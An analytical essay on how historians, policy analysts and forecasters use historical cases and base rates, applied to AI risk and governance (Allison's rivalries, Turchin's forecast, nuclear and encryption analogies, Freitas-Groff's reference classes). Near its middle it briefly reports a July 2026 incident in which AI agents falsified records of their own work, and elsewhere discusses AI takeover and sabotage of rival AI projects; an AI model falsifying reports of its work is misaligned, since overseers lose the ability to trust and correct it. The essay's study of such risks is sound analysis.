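The original authors retracted the paper in 2021. According to Retraction Watch (2021), they accepted that they should have marked the gods as absent, or inferred to be absent, in the dataset instead of converting the blanks during the analysis, but said their refined data still strongly supported the conclusion. One of them had earlier argued, in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, that the reversal depended on incorrect historical assumptions. Their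 corrected paper, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reports that the main findings did not change significantly. The retraction therefore does not settle whether complex societies or moralizing gods came first. Beheim told Retraction Watch that the objection was less to the conclusion than to the authors' lack of transparency about how much data was missing.

Missing records make it hard to code the causes of state collapse. If no account of an epidemic survives from a state's last years, there may have been no epidemic, or nobody may have written about it. Researchers should record these two possibilities separately and tell readers how many entries are guesses.

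### Twelve wars in sixteen rivalries

The political scientist Graham Allison made a much smaller count famous in his book *Destined for War* (2017). He listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them (75%) ended in war. Allison called this pattern Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who thought that the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta had made war between them inevitable. People often quote the 75% figure when they discuss the United States and China.

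Sixteen cases are too few to estimate the rate of war precisely. Even if every case is coded correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48%, or roughly even odds, to 93%. If each rivalry had a 50% chance of ending in war, 12 or more of the 16 would still do so about 4% of the time.

Critics also dispute how the cases are coded. Joseph Nye pointed out that Britain, then the leading power, allowed Prussia to create a German empire in 1871 without going to war, and asked whether Britain's relations with Germany up to 1914 should count as one case or two. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argued that Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 went to war because they feared they had peaked, a different mechanism from the one Allison describes. Other coding changes are easy to defend, and some of them raise the share of cases that ended in war.

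| Change to Allison's list | Wars | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Add Britain's acceptance of German unification | 12 | 17 | 71% |
| Remove Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Remove Germany's rise since 1990, among allies | 12 | 15 | 80% |
| Count Portugal's 1475 invasion of Castile as a war | 13 | 16 | 81% |

None of these changes moves the rate much, and all the results are well inside the original interval. Missing cases could matter more, because a country that quietly overtook another is easier to overlook than a rivalry that ended in a great war. If eight peaceful transitions are missing, the rate falls to 12 in 24, or 50%.

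The interval is also too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the cases are independent. But Germany appears in four of them and the Habsburgs in three, and the two world wars were hardly separate tests of what happens when a power rises.

### Turchin's forecast for 2020

All of these studies explain events that had already happened. In 2010 Peter Turchin, who had moved from studying animal populations to studying history, used a historical theory to make a forecast. In a short letter to *Nature*, he wrote that the next decade would probably bring "growing instability" to the United States and western Europe.

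The theory comes from the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who developed it to explain revolutions. It compares them to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly and predictably but the trigger is hard to foresee. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, describe how the model calculates political stress by multiplying three kinds of pressure:

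- The mass of people become easier to mobilise when wages fall relative to the economy, and when more people are young and live in cities.
- Members of the elite compete harder when there are more of them for each government post, and when their incomes fall relative to the economy.
- The state weakens when its debt grows and fewer people trust it.

Political stress is the product of the three pressures, so moderate increases compound. If all three rise by 20%, it rises by about 73%, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728.

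To test the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev counted riots and peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people up to 2018. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern. Unrest had been low or falling for decades before then, so extending the trend would have predicted the wrong direction. Time magazine reports that Turchin had expected turmoil in the United States to peak around 2020. The mass protests in the summer of 2020 and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 fit that expectation well.

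The forecast deserves credit for the direction and the date, but it was vague about the size of the change. Turchin did not say in advance how much unrest would count as success, and he later helped choose the measures and score the forecast. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as common as riots, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. More peaceful protest could be as much a sign of an active democracy as of a state in trouble. The counts also rely on news reports, which may have become more complete. Turchin and Korotayev checked their US riot data against a second database, but that comparison stopped in 2010, just before the rise they wanted to measure.

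France, Italy and Spain had similar increases. Turchin and Korotayev found this striking because the countries' earlier histories of unrest were so different, but they had full models only for the United States and Britain. A shock that all five countries shared, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones, could have caused the increases whether or not the theory is right. Many historians also distrust the approach because they think crises depend too much on particular people and accidents.

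A likelihood ratio shows roughly how much the success should count. Suppose unrest had an 80% chance of growing if the theory was right, and a 40% chance if it was wrong, since unrest was so low in 2010 that it had more room to rise than to fall. The ratio is then 2, and someone who had given the theory a 30% chance should now give it about 46%. These figures are invented, but the true ratio is unlikely to be very large for a forecast with two main possible outcomes. People also remember this forecast partly because it came true, so a fair assessment would include the failed forecasts that other theorists of history made at the time.

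Turchin's prediction would be more informative to score if it were narrower. Time reports that he thinks crises of this kind typically last five to 15 years. A crisis that peaked around 2020 could end almost any time before the mid-2030s and still fit that prediction.

### What the death rate of states can say about AI

Ciliberti's average implies that an empire had about a 6.5% chance of ending in any 20-year period. Using this as the chance that AI brings down a modern government would be a mistake, because the figure combines conquests, family feuds, coups and famines, and many of the endings were just changes of ruler.

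No state in the premodern data had AI, so the absence of AI-caused collapses in that data is not evidence that AI is safe, just as a lack of reported side effects is not evidence that a drug is safe if nobody has taken it. The list of states before 1800 would look the same whether AI will add 0.01% or 5% a year to the risk of state failure. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore 1, and adding another thousand ancient states would not change it.

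The data are more useful for studying how institutions respond to strain, because some of that response may not depend on the strain's source. If AI weakened a society gradually, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative version of the risk, we would expect the society to recover more and more slowly from shocks before it collapsed. The Neolithic and Pueblo evidence suggests that this slowing sometimes happens. Officials could look for it now by recording how long courts, hospitals or tax offices take to return to normal after each cyberattack or software failure. Increasingly long recoveries from similar incidents would be a reason for concern even if no single incident was serious.

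Modern societies may also be sturdier than the ones in the data. Scheffer told Resource that technology and international economic cooperation could stabilise them, although he did not rule out that the old pattern still applies. Tim Lenton, a co-author of the study, points out that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so. A list of start and end dates leaves out most of what those societies did, so to learn from them, researchers would have to record the crises that states survived, the reforms they made and how long those reforms took.

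Even a complete record of recoveries would give little warning of a sudden AI takeover. Slowing recovery is a warning sign only when a system weakens gradually, and AI systems could seize control of a government whose courts and tax offices had been working well the day before.

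## How policy analysts use and check historical comparisons

Officials who must decide within days cannot compile hundreds of cases, so they usually rely on one or two episodes they and their colleagues remember. In July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to discuss committing 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against it, and three colleagues attacked his arguments in turn. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, then said staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war and asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?"

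### What analogies did in 1965

As the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong explains in *Analogies at War* (1992), Lodge argued that Western indolence at Munich led to a world war, so abandoning South Vietnam, which would also be indolence, would lead to another. The argument leaves out why giving way to Hitler led to war and whether the same cause was present in Vietnam.

Khong thinks Johnson's officials used analogies for six purposes. Analogies helped them work out what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake and what to do about it. Officials also used them to judge whether each option would succeed, whether it was morally right and what might go wrong. Three analogies mattered most, and they did not all support the same policy.

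| Analogy | Lesson that officials drew | Policy it favoured in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Giving in to an aggressor leads to a bigger war | Intervene |
| Korea, 1950–1953 | American troops can stop a communist attack, but China may join in if they go too far | Intervene gradually and with limits |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | A Western army can lose to Vietnamese communists, as the French did | Get out |

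The Munich analogy could persuade an official to fight, but it gave no guidance on how much force to use. The Korean analogy supported fighting and also suggested limits, because American troops had saved the South but had drawn China into the war by advancing towards its border. Johnson sent troops to Vietnam but rejected the most aggressive options, such as calling up the reserves. Ball's warnings about the French defeat had little effect, although he repeated his case in a memorandum in late June. According to Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, Johnson was then close to raising troop numbers from 70,000 to over 200,000.

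Officials might also choose a policy for other reasons and look for a precedent afterwards. In *A Framework for Foresight*, Donato (2024) suggests that politicians use history to support their positions rather than to inform them. They have good reason to do so, since experiments in *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* found that analogies make Americans more confident in their leaders' foreign policy decisions.

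Khong tested whether analogies influenced officials' decisions or only justified them. He counted the analogies that officials used in public and in private between 1950 and 1966. Officials who used a comparison only to win over the public would be expected to drop it in private. He then checked whether each analogy's lessons supported the option that Johnson chose and counted against the options he rejected, a method called the congruence procedure. He used declassified documents and interviews with surviving officials to help reconstruct their reasoning.

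The best single piece of evidence may be a note Johnson wrote to himself, quoted in Khong's *Beware of Munich* (2021): "To give in = another Munich." Johnson had nobody to persuade in that note. Lodge's remark is weaker evidence because he made it in a meeting with the president, where he had an audience even though the meeting was private.

Domestic politics could explain the same decisions. Record's *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy* (1998) argues that Johnson feared a backlash that would destroy his presidency if he abandoned South Vietnam. He also wanted to protect his domestic programme, which gave him a reason to keep the war small. These motives fit gradual escalation about as well as the Korean analogy does, so the congruence procedure cannot rule them out. Duffy's *The Agent-Structure Co-Constitution and the Vietnam Commitment Decisions* (2003) makes a related criticism,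 that Khong overemphasised individuals' choices and neglected the structures around them. Khong had earlier objected, in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options* (2002), that Duffy did not judge the book by the outcomes it tried to explain. The private record makes it hard to believe that the analogies were only rhetoric, but it does not show that Johnson would have withdrawn without them.

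Analogies can be useful. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy worried about repeating the mistakes of 1914 and about launching a surprise attack like Japan's on Pearl Harbor, which is partly why he chose a naval blockade over an air strike. But one analogy can lead to another without anyone checking the first. According to FPRI (2016), an American think tank, comparisons with the First World War influenced the American response to the Balkan wars of the 1990s. Comparisons with the Balkans then influenced the response to Libya in 2011, and comparisons with Libya influenced the response to Syria.

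### Neustadt and May's working method

The historian Ernest May thought officials generally used history badly but could learn to do better. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), he and the political scientist Richard Neustadt gave them a procedure short enough to use during a crisis. Officials first sort what they believe about the present into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. They then list the similarities and differences between the present and each past case that comes to mind. Writing down the differences is a useful safeguard because people tend to remember cases that look like the present one.

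Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new facts would make someone give up a presumption. They called this "Alexander's question", after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who asked something similar in 1976. A new strain of swine flu had killed an American soldier, and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Alexander asked what evidence would persuade them to stockpile vaccine and wait, but his colleagues did not pursue the point. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness.

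Analysts who list the differences between two cases also need to ask which ones would change the outcome. Johnson's advisers showed that a list alone does not guarantee a good decision. In October 1964 Ball wrote down how Vietnam differed from Korea. South Korea had a stable government, a United Nations mandate and an enemy that had openly invaded, and South Vietnam had none of these. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, also listed differences, but he used them to dismiss the French defeat as a precedent. He argued that France had been a colonial power with a divided public, whereas the United States was helping a people under attack. Ball's differences affected whether intervention could work, but Bundy's had little bearing on whether a foreign army could defeat a determined enemy on behalf of a weak government.

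One popular comparison for AI regulation is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the agency was a precedent for regulating technology. Someone might use this comparison to claim that a similar agency could stop dangerous AI from spreading.

- **Known:** Developers need many advanced chips to train the most capable models, and few companies make those chips. Somebody who obtains a copy of a trained model does not have to train it again.
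- **Unclear:** Inspectors may struggle to find hidden chips, which do not give off radiation as uranium does. Ordinary computers may eventually be enough to build dangerous models.
- **Presumed:** Rival governments will recognise the same danger and let inspectors in.

AI and nuclear technology both have civilian and military uses, and some experts fear a catastrophe from either. Critics of the comparison usually say that Hiroshima united the world against nuclear weapons, while AI has had no such shock. They also say that peaceful uses are easier to separate from dangerous ones in nuclear technology than in AI.

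Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that both differences are smaller than they look. The IAEA began work only in 1957, and several people who shaped the early nuclear age thought nobody could stop the weapons from spreading. Most later proliferation crises were disputes about where peaceful use ended. Röhrlich adds that governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

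People can copy software but not uranium, and this difference does affect the outcome. If a country diverts uranium, its accounts no longer balance and an inspector may notice, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. The comparison therefore gives more support to an agency that counts chips than to one that tracks models. The case for counting chips would fail if someone built a dangerous model on ordinary computers, which gives Alexander's question a clear answer.

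### Four technologies that governments tried to control

Comparing AI with several technologies makes it easier to see which differences matter. Vermeer (2024) chose four for *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled these technologies, which also differ from one another in useful ways.

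| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Nuclear controls worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever had them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. The United States failed to keep its nuclear secrets, so later efforts focused on things inspectors could find, such as fissile material, test explosions and missiles.

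Attempts to control encryption went badly. Academics invented a powerful new form of it in the 1970s, and the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined foreign users got it anyway, while American software companies probably lost sales. The weakened versions made for export also left security flaws that were still being found in 2023.

Efforts to restrict genetic engineering have included one success and one failure. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to resume the work with restrictions. Editing human embryos raised wider ethical questions and involved many more people, who could not agree so easily. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in breach of his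 country's rules, and a court later sent him to prison. Vermeer infers that a pause in AI research is unlikely to hold unless people first agree on the risks.

His conclusions depend on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and reliant on hardware that governments can monitor, a system like the one that governs nuclear technology might suit it. If the risks are minimal, private bodies could set standards by consensus, as they do for the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, he suggests building agreement among researchers, as at Asilomar, and warns against aggressive controls like those that failed for encryption.

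These conditional statements are more useful than the claim that AI is like uranium, because people can check whether the conditions hold. But a single AI system can move from one condition to another. A model may be expensive to train but cheap to use once its developer publishes it or someone steals it. A government that had built nuclear-style controls on training would then face a problem closer to controlling encryption.

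Vermeer lists the internet as low-risk because its early developers foresaw no danger to human safety or national security, although such dangers appeared later. Someone applying his test in 1975 would have rated the internet low-risk and been partly wrong. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but by the time people can see its effects, changing it has become expensive.

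Four cases are also too few to show which feature made controls work. Nuclear technology is the only one of the four that stayed hard to develop, and it was also the most widely feared. Its controls may have worked because of the expense, the fear or the physical properties of uranium. Graham Allison's sixteen rivalries were already too few to give a reliable rate of war, and Vermeer has only four cases. He does not calculate a rate, and he ends by quoting a warning that nobody knows which half of history's lessons are wrong.

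### History at a RAND workshop

People can also use history to imagine policies. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. The organisers described two attractive futures set in 2045 and asked participants how the world might have reached them, a technique called backcasting.

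In a scenario called *Rising Choir*, robots do more than 95% of daily tasks, and an AI tool lets billions of people take part directly in political decisions. In another, *The Singularis*, people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them, and everyone works about ten hours a week. Over lunch, the organisers presented three episodes from economic history: the displacement of workers by machines, the investment booms and crashes that accompanied technologies such as electricity, and the American monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

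The morning groups mostly criticised the scenarios. After lunch they talked more broadly about institutions and regulation. Many participants expected AI to concentrate economic power as the old monopolies had, and some thought governments might eventually have to regulate AI services the way they regulate electricity or water. They also worried that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI because so much research had moved into private companies.

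Participants sometimes disagreed about the history itself. Some said that regulation had stopped innovation on the railways, while others blamed trade unions. Until they settled that question, they could not use the railways to judge whether regulation would slow AI.

Lempert and colleagues think the history broadened the discussion, but they did not formally test this. The participants might have taken a wider view in the afternoon anyway, because they had spent the morning on their objections. The organisers suggest running some workshops with the historical cases and some without, which would be a much better test.

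They also chose to leave out disasters and existential risk. One afternoon group argued that AI would be less transformative than some people expect and would certainly not escape human control and repeatedly improve itself. The railways and the telegraph are not evidence for the second claim, because neither could have escaped control or improved itself, whether or not AI can.

### Does a useful precedent have to be similar?

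*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz selected them from searches of academic databases and the web, and from the references in the works she found. The works deal with four kinds of problem.

| Problem | Example from nuclear history | Lesson that researchers propose for AI |
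|---|---|---|
| Developing a new technology | Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project | Secrecy will not buy much time, so do the safety work early |
| Security between rival states | Each side could destroy the other | States might deter a rival's bid for superintelligence by threatening its computing infrastructure |
| International institutions | Inspectors monitored nuclear material | Control advanced chips |
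| Safety at home | Nuclear operators had to show that their plants were safe | Make developers show that risks stay below a set limit |

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology usually object that AI has uses throughout the economy, exists largely as software, changes quickly and comes mostly from private companies, and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that many uses of the analogy do not require the two to be closely similar. Analysts can use nuclear history to find concepts for thinking about rivalry, learn from policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

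In 2019 Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, who later joined the Biden administration, rejected the Cold War policy of containment as a model for American policy towards China. They still borrowed military hotlines and arms control agreements from the Cold War, as Khong notes with approval. People can take a tool from a past case without expecting events to follow the same course.

The defence of historical comparisons is convincing when the aim is to widen the range of options. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. The plan shows that a powerful government once seriously considered giving up national control of nuclear technology. That precedent may help people propose something similar for AI, though it doesn't show that such a proposal would succeed.

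Borrowed concepts need more support when analysts use them to predict behaviour. Some researchers have adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from seeking dominance because rivals could sabotage their AI projects. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing that the other can strike back. The AI version would work only if governments could tell how far a rival had progressed and could stop it in time. Analysts cannot determine either from Cold War history, because both depend on intelligence gathering and on how easily a project could move or hide its computers.

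A warning that a policy will probably fail is also a kind of prediction. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the researchers in the review, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved the American lead. If he is right, China might reject an AI agreement that preserved an American lead. The comparison can hold even though chips are very different from uranium, because it depends on how rival governments behave.

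It still depends on Boudreaux being right about the cause. Other scholars in the review also blame growing Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. If sovereignty was the main obstacle, a plan that treated both countries equally could fail too, and we can't test whether a fairer plan would have worked in 1946.

Hatz is right that two technologies need not be alike overall for a comparison to be useful. But predicting success or failure requires the same cause to be at work in both cases. The review left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it may have missed authors who studied nuclear history and concluded that it offered no lessons. The review shows that researchers find many uses for the nuclear analogy, but not how often those uses lead to good policy.

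### Why analysts prefer regulated technologies to fallen empires

Analysts who write for governments choose cases that involve agencies, treaties and licences, because their readers can create such things. These cases are also better documented, and the states involved resemble modern ones. An official who reads about encryption can decide not to repeat the export controls, but can't draw a comparable instruction from the fall of Rome. Record thinks events are generally less instructive the more distant they are in time and place, which would count heavily against Rome.

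However, choosing regulated technologies as comparisons leaves out the outcomes that people fear most from AI. Governments sometimes failed to control encryption or gene editing, but they survived to write new rules. A technology that had destroyed its regulators would have left no agency to study. This is selection on the outcome again, in the opposite direction from lists of fallen empires, which leave out the empires that survived.

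Uranium also has no aims and cannot deceive an inspector, so the many deceptions in nuclear history were all the work of people. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, however, AI agents falsified some of the records of their own work. Rome's governors and the Spaniards' allies in Mexico are better cases for studying what happens when someone relies on a party with its own aims.

Empires have the opposite gap. They provide no experience of controlling the supply of a component or testing a product before release.

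An analyst can use different kinds of cases for different parts of the same plan. Nuclear history suggests that an AI inspection agency should start by counting chips. Jurors in Rome's extortion court sympathized with the defendants, which is a reason not to let a company's own AI models inspect that company.

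## How forecasters turn history into probabilities

Forecasters have to say how likely an outcome is, whereas an official can borrow an idea from nuclear history without giving a probability. Forecasters usually get a probability from history by reference-class forecasting. They choose a set of past events that the future event seems to belong to, count how often the outcome occurred in that set, and start from that base rate. Then they adjust it for whatever is special about the new case.

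The method works well for everyday plans. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who planned exactly where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In a similar experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, as they said they had with earlier essays. Someone who ignored the students' plans and asked only about their last essay would have predicted the date correctly.

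Psychologists call it taking the outside view when a forecaster estimates a probability from how often something happened in similar past cases. Taking the inside view means working from the details of the case at hand. The outside view does best when there are many past cases and they closely resemble the new one. Nobody has a record of earlier superhuman AI systems, so a forecaster who wants a base rate for an AI catastrophe has to take it from something else.

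### Six sources for a base rate

In 2023, Freitas-Groff collected possible reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that surpasses people across the whole range of intellectual work. For each class, he estimated the chance of human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI would control, or both. Neither measure quite matches what people fear, because extinction leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, and AI control of resources could include futures in which people are better off.

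His estimates for a fifty-year period were as follows, with weighted averages in brackets:

| Reference class | What he counted | Chance of extinction | Share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Animals lost after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 0–67% (6.7%) | Near 0–50% (6%) |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks | 0–0.06% (0.005%) | – |
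| Past inventions | Inventions that seemed threatening or important | 0.6–6.3% (3.9%) | 1.3–17.8% (13.7%) |
| Product defects | Problems with cars, drugs and meat | Near 0–58.5% (2.3%) | – |
| AI systems so far | Reported accidents, and work that AI could automate | 0–0.1% (0.07%) | 34.3–69.3% (30.5%) |
| States and corporations | Their shares of spending, jobs and assets | – | 4.7–50% (20%) |

For inventions, the last column gives the chance that a major invention transforms the world, which he used as a stand-in for control.

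Some reference classes contain very different things. The 58.5% for product defects is the share of car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years, but only 1.35% of new drugs left the market because of a safety problem. It is hard to say which, if either, is like an AI system that kills everyone. The figures for states also vary widely. Nearly everyone is a citizen of some state, but governments employ only about 18% of workers in rich countries. States and corporations also consist of people, so their power is still human power in a way that an AI system's might not be.

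One average in the table, 30.5%, can't be right because it is lower than every estimate it summarises. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and warns against treating it as the final word. It is safest to read the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

He combined the classes and estimated a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and an AI share of resources of between 5% and 60%. He concluded from these estimates that AI is likely to control much of the world even if extinction is unlikely. The evidence for control is weaker than it looks, however, because part of it comes from how much work AI could automate, and a company whose machines do all the work still controls its resources unless the machines stop obeying it.

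### Which animals count

Freitas-Groff gave newly dominant species the most weight, so they affect the result most. He did this because many warnings about AI already compare it to such a species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

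About half of very large animal species died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomers, the base rate is 50%. But other apes are also clever compared with the animals around them, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, they have never wiped out another species. The rate falls to 6.25% when averaged over the eight species of great ape, and to 0.11% when averaged over about 450 species of primate.

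Each calculation uses the same extinctions, yet the highest answer is 450 times the lowest. Choosing between them requires a view about causes. Joe Carlsmith, who has estimated the risk of AI takeover, has pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. If he is right, greater intelligence alone does not give one species control over another, and the forecaster has to decide whether an AI system would have whatever else gave humans that control.

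Humans killed other species by hunting them, spreading disease and using up what they lived on. Freitas-Groff treats these as versions of one pattern, in which a species expands without regard for its neighbours. That is a reasonable description, but applying it to AI assumes that AI will disregard people. People dispute that part of the AI argument most, since developers are trying to build systems that do have regard for people, an influence that mammoths never had over humans.

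His data on invasive animals suggest that the harm a newcomer does depends on its behaviour as well as its arrival. Each predatory mammal that reached an island raised a bird species' risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals did not raise it.

Freitas-Groff also had to convert prehistoric timescales into AI timescales. Humans took thousands of years to do this damage, so an AI system working at the same pace would do almost none of it in fifty years. But if the amount of thinking matters rather than the number of years, fast computers could do as much thinking in those fifty years as humans have done in all of history. He gave the two possibilities equal weight, which is a fair way to handle ignorance, but that weighting is his judgement and isn't based on fossil evidence.

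### Seven inventions or eighty-one

Freitas-Groff asked how often inventions that might once have seemed able to end humanity had done so, and the answer is never. Dividing zero by the number of such inventions would give a risk of zero, but the record is too short to justify that much confidence.

He avoided this by starting from a prior, which is a spread of belief over the possible extinction rates before anyone looks at the record. His choice, written Beta(0.5, 0.5), has the same effect as adding half an extinction and half a harmless invention to the record. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is

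*p* = 0.5 / (*n* + 1).

With no inventions at all, this gives 50%. Each harmless invention then lowers it:

| Threatening inventions so far | Calculation | Estimated risk from the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 / 8 | 6.25% |
| 9 | 0.5 / 10 | 5% |
| 81 | 0.5 / 82 | 0.6% |

The three rows roughly match his three ways of counting. In one, he counted every invention for which he could imagine a story ending in extinction, which gives the figure near 0.6%. In another, he grouped those inventions into distinct categories, which gives 5%. In the third, he took the share of emerging technologies that people worry about today and applied it to past inventions to estimate how many would have seemed dangerous, which gives about 6%.

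The formula uses no information about AI. A forecaster who lists the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb separately gets a lower risk from AI than one who lists nuclear weapons once. The result also depends on the prior. Another common prior treats every extinction rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The formula then becomes 1/(*n* + 2), which gives a risk of 11% for seven inventions and 1.2% for eighty-one.

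Surviving seven inventions also rules out very little. If each had carried a 48% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have survived all seven about 1% of the time. Freitas-Groff used this 1% cut-off to calculate an upper limit on the risk per invention for each way of counting inventions. With eighty-one inventions, the limit is about 5.5%.

Only survivors can compile a record of this kind, so it will show no extinctions whether the inventions were safe or humanity was lucky. Freitas-Groff raises this selection effect as a problem for estimates of natural risks, which draw on a much longer history, but it also limits what anyone can learn from inventions. However, he thinks his formula probably overestimates the risk, because it ignores the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived.

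### Two averages, a hundredfold apart

Having weighted his estimates, Freitas-Groff averaged them in two ways. The ordinary weighted average gave a chance of extinction within fifty years of about 4%. The geometric average, which multiplies the values together and takes a root, gave about 0.03%. (He applied it to odds, which are almost the same as probabilities when the numbers are small.)

If one reference class gives a 10% chance of extinction and another gives 0.001%, their ordinary average is about 5%, because the smaller number barely affects it. Their geometric average is 0.1%, which is a hundred times smaller than the first estimate and a hundred times larger than the second. Forecasters often use geometric averages to combine people's opinions about one question, but it is less clear that the method suits reference classes. If there is an even chance that the 10% class is the right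 one, the chance of extinction is about 5%, however small the other estimate is.

Freitas-Groff intended these numbers as a starting point for people to adjust using arguments about AI itself. The starting point still matters after that adjustment. Strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise a prior of 4% to 29%, but a prior of 0.03% only to 0.3%.

He concluded that most reference classes do not support a probability of extinction above 50%, and that the risk is large enough to take seriously without relying on speculation. The first conclusion holds up well, since only the most extreme ways of counting car recalls and prehistoric extinctions give more than 50%. The second depends on including animals or inventions as reference classes. Someone who accepted only the known extinction threats would start from a probability of about 1 in 20,000.

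### The argument over the outside view

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already arguing about such estimates on a mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to support an outside view. He thought that people offer analogies instead, and tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be.

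Hanson (2005), in a reply also titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, suggested using as a reference class all the cases in which somebody predicted an event that they said was unlike anything before, and seeing how often the event happened. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what such a collection would show. He asked why they should not instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that detailed reasoning about a single case goes wrong so often that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

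By 2010 Yudkowsky had a name for what happens next. In "reference class tennis", each side answers the other's class with one of its own. He gave three examples for AI that improves itself:

| Reference class | Earlier members | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Religious prophecies such as the apocalypse of Daniel | Nothing much happens |
| Sudden increases in the rate of growth | Animal brains, human hunters, farming, industry | The economy starts doubling every week or two |
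| Changes in how design happens | The origin of life, the start of human invention | Past trends stop being a guide |

A user of the forum LessWrong had proposed prophecies as a reference class for AI, and Hanson had proposed increases in growth. Yudkowsky added the third class to show how easy it is to propose one. He wrote that whatever AI eventually does, somebody will be able to say afterwards which class it belonged to. By contrast, a forecaster dealing with students' essays is predicting one more case like many already observed. For AI, Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions would be vague.

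In the comments below the post, Hanson said that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that his replies had gone well beyond projecting growth rates. He also pointed out that reasoning about causes has its own weakness, because it relies on broad concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and people should ask how reliable those concepts have been in others' predictions. This good objection resembles what Matthew Barnett's critics told him about doing without analogies. Yudkowsky's suggestion to list the underlying events without their labels is also useful, because the label "four sudden increases in growth" makes the events seem more like a dataset than they do when listed individually.

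Kokotajlo later argued that the term "outside view" did more harm than good. He had heard people use it to mean extrapolating a trend, trusting experts, averaging several methods, and feeling that an idea was too weird to be true. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, although the experiments that earned the outside view its good reputation were about reference classes. He asked people to say which method they meant.

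Yudkowsky proposed a rule for recognizing when a forecaster is using an analogy. If the new case differs from the past examples more than they differ from one another, the forecast is an analogy, however many examples there are. One reader answered that the difference is a matter of degree, because even someone who predicts this year's Christmas shopping from the last ten years is assuming that this year will be similar. That is true, but the rule still identifies the bad cases. A superhuman AI system differs from a recalled drug far more than one drug differs from another. Base rates of state collapse fail for the same reason when people apply them to AI.

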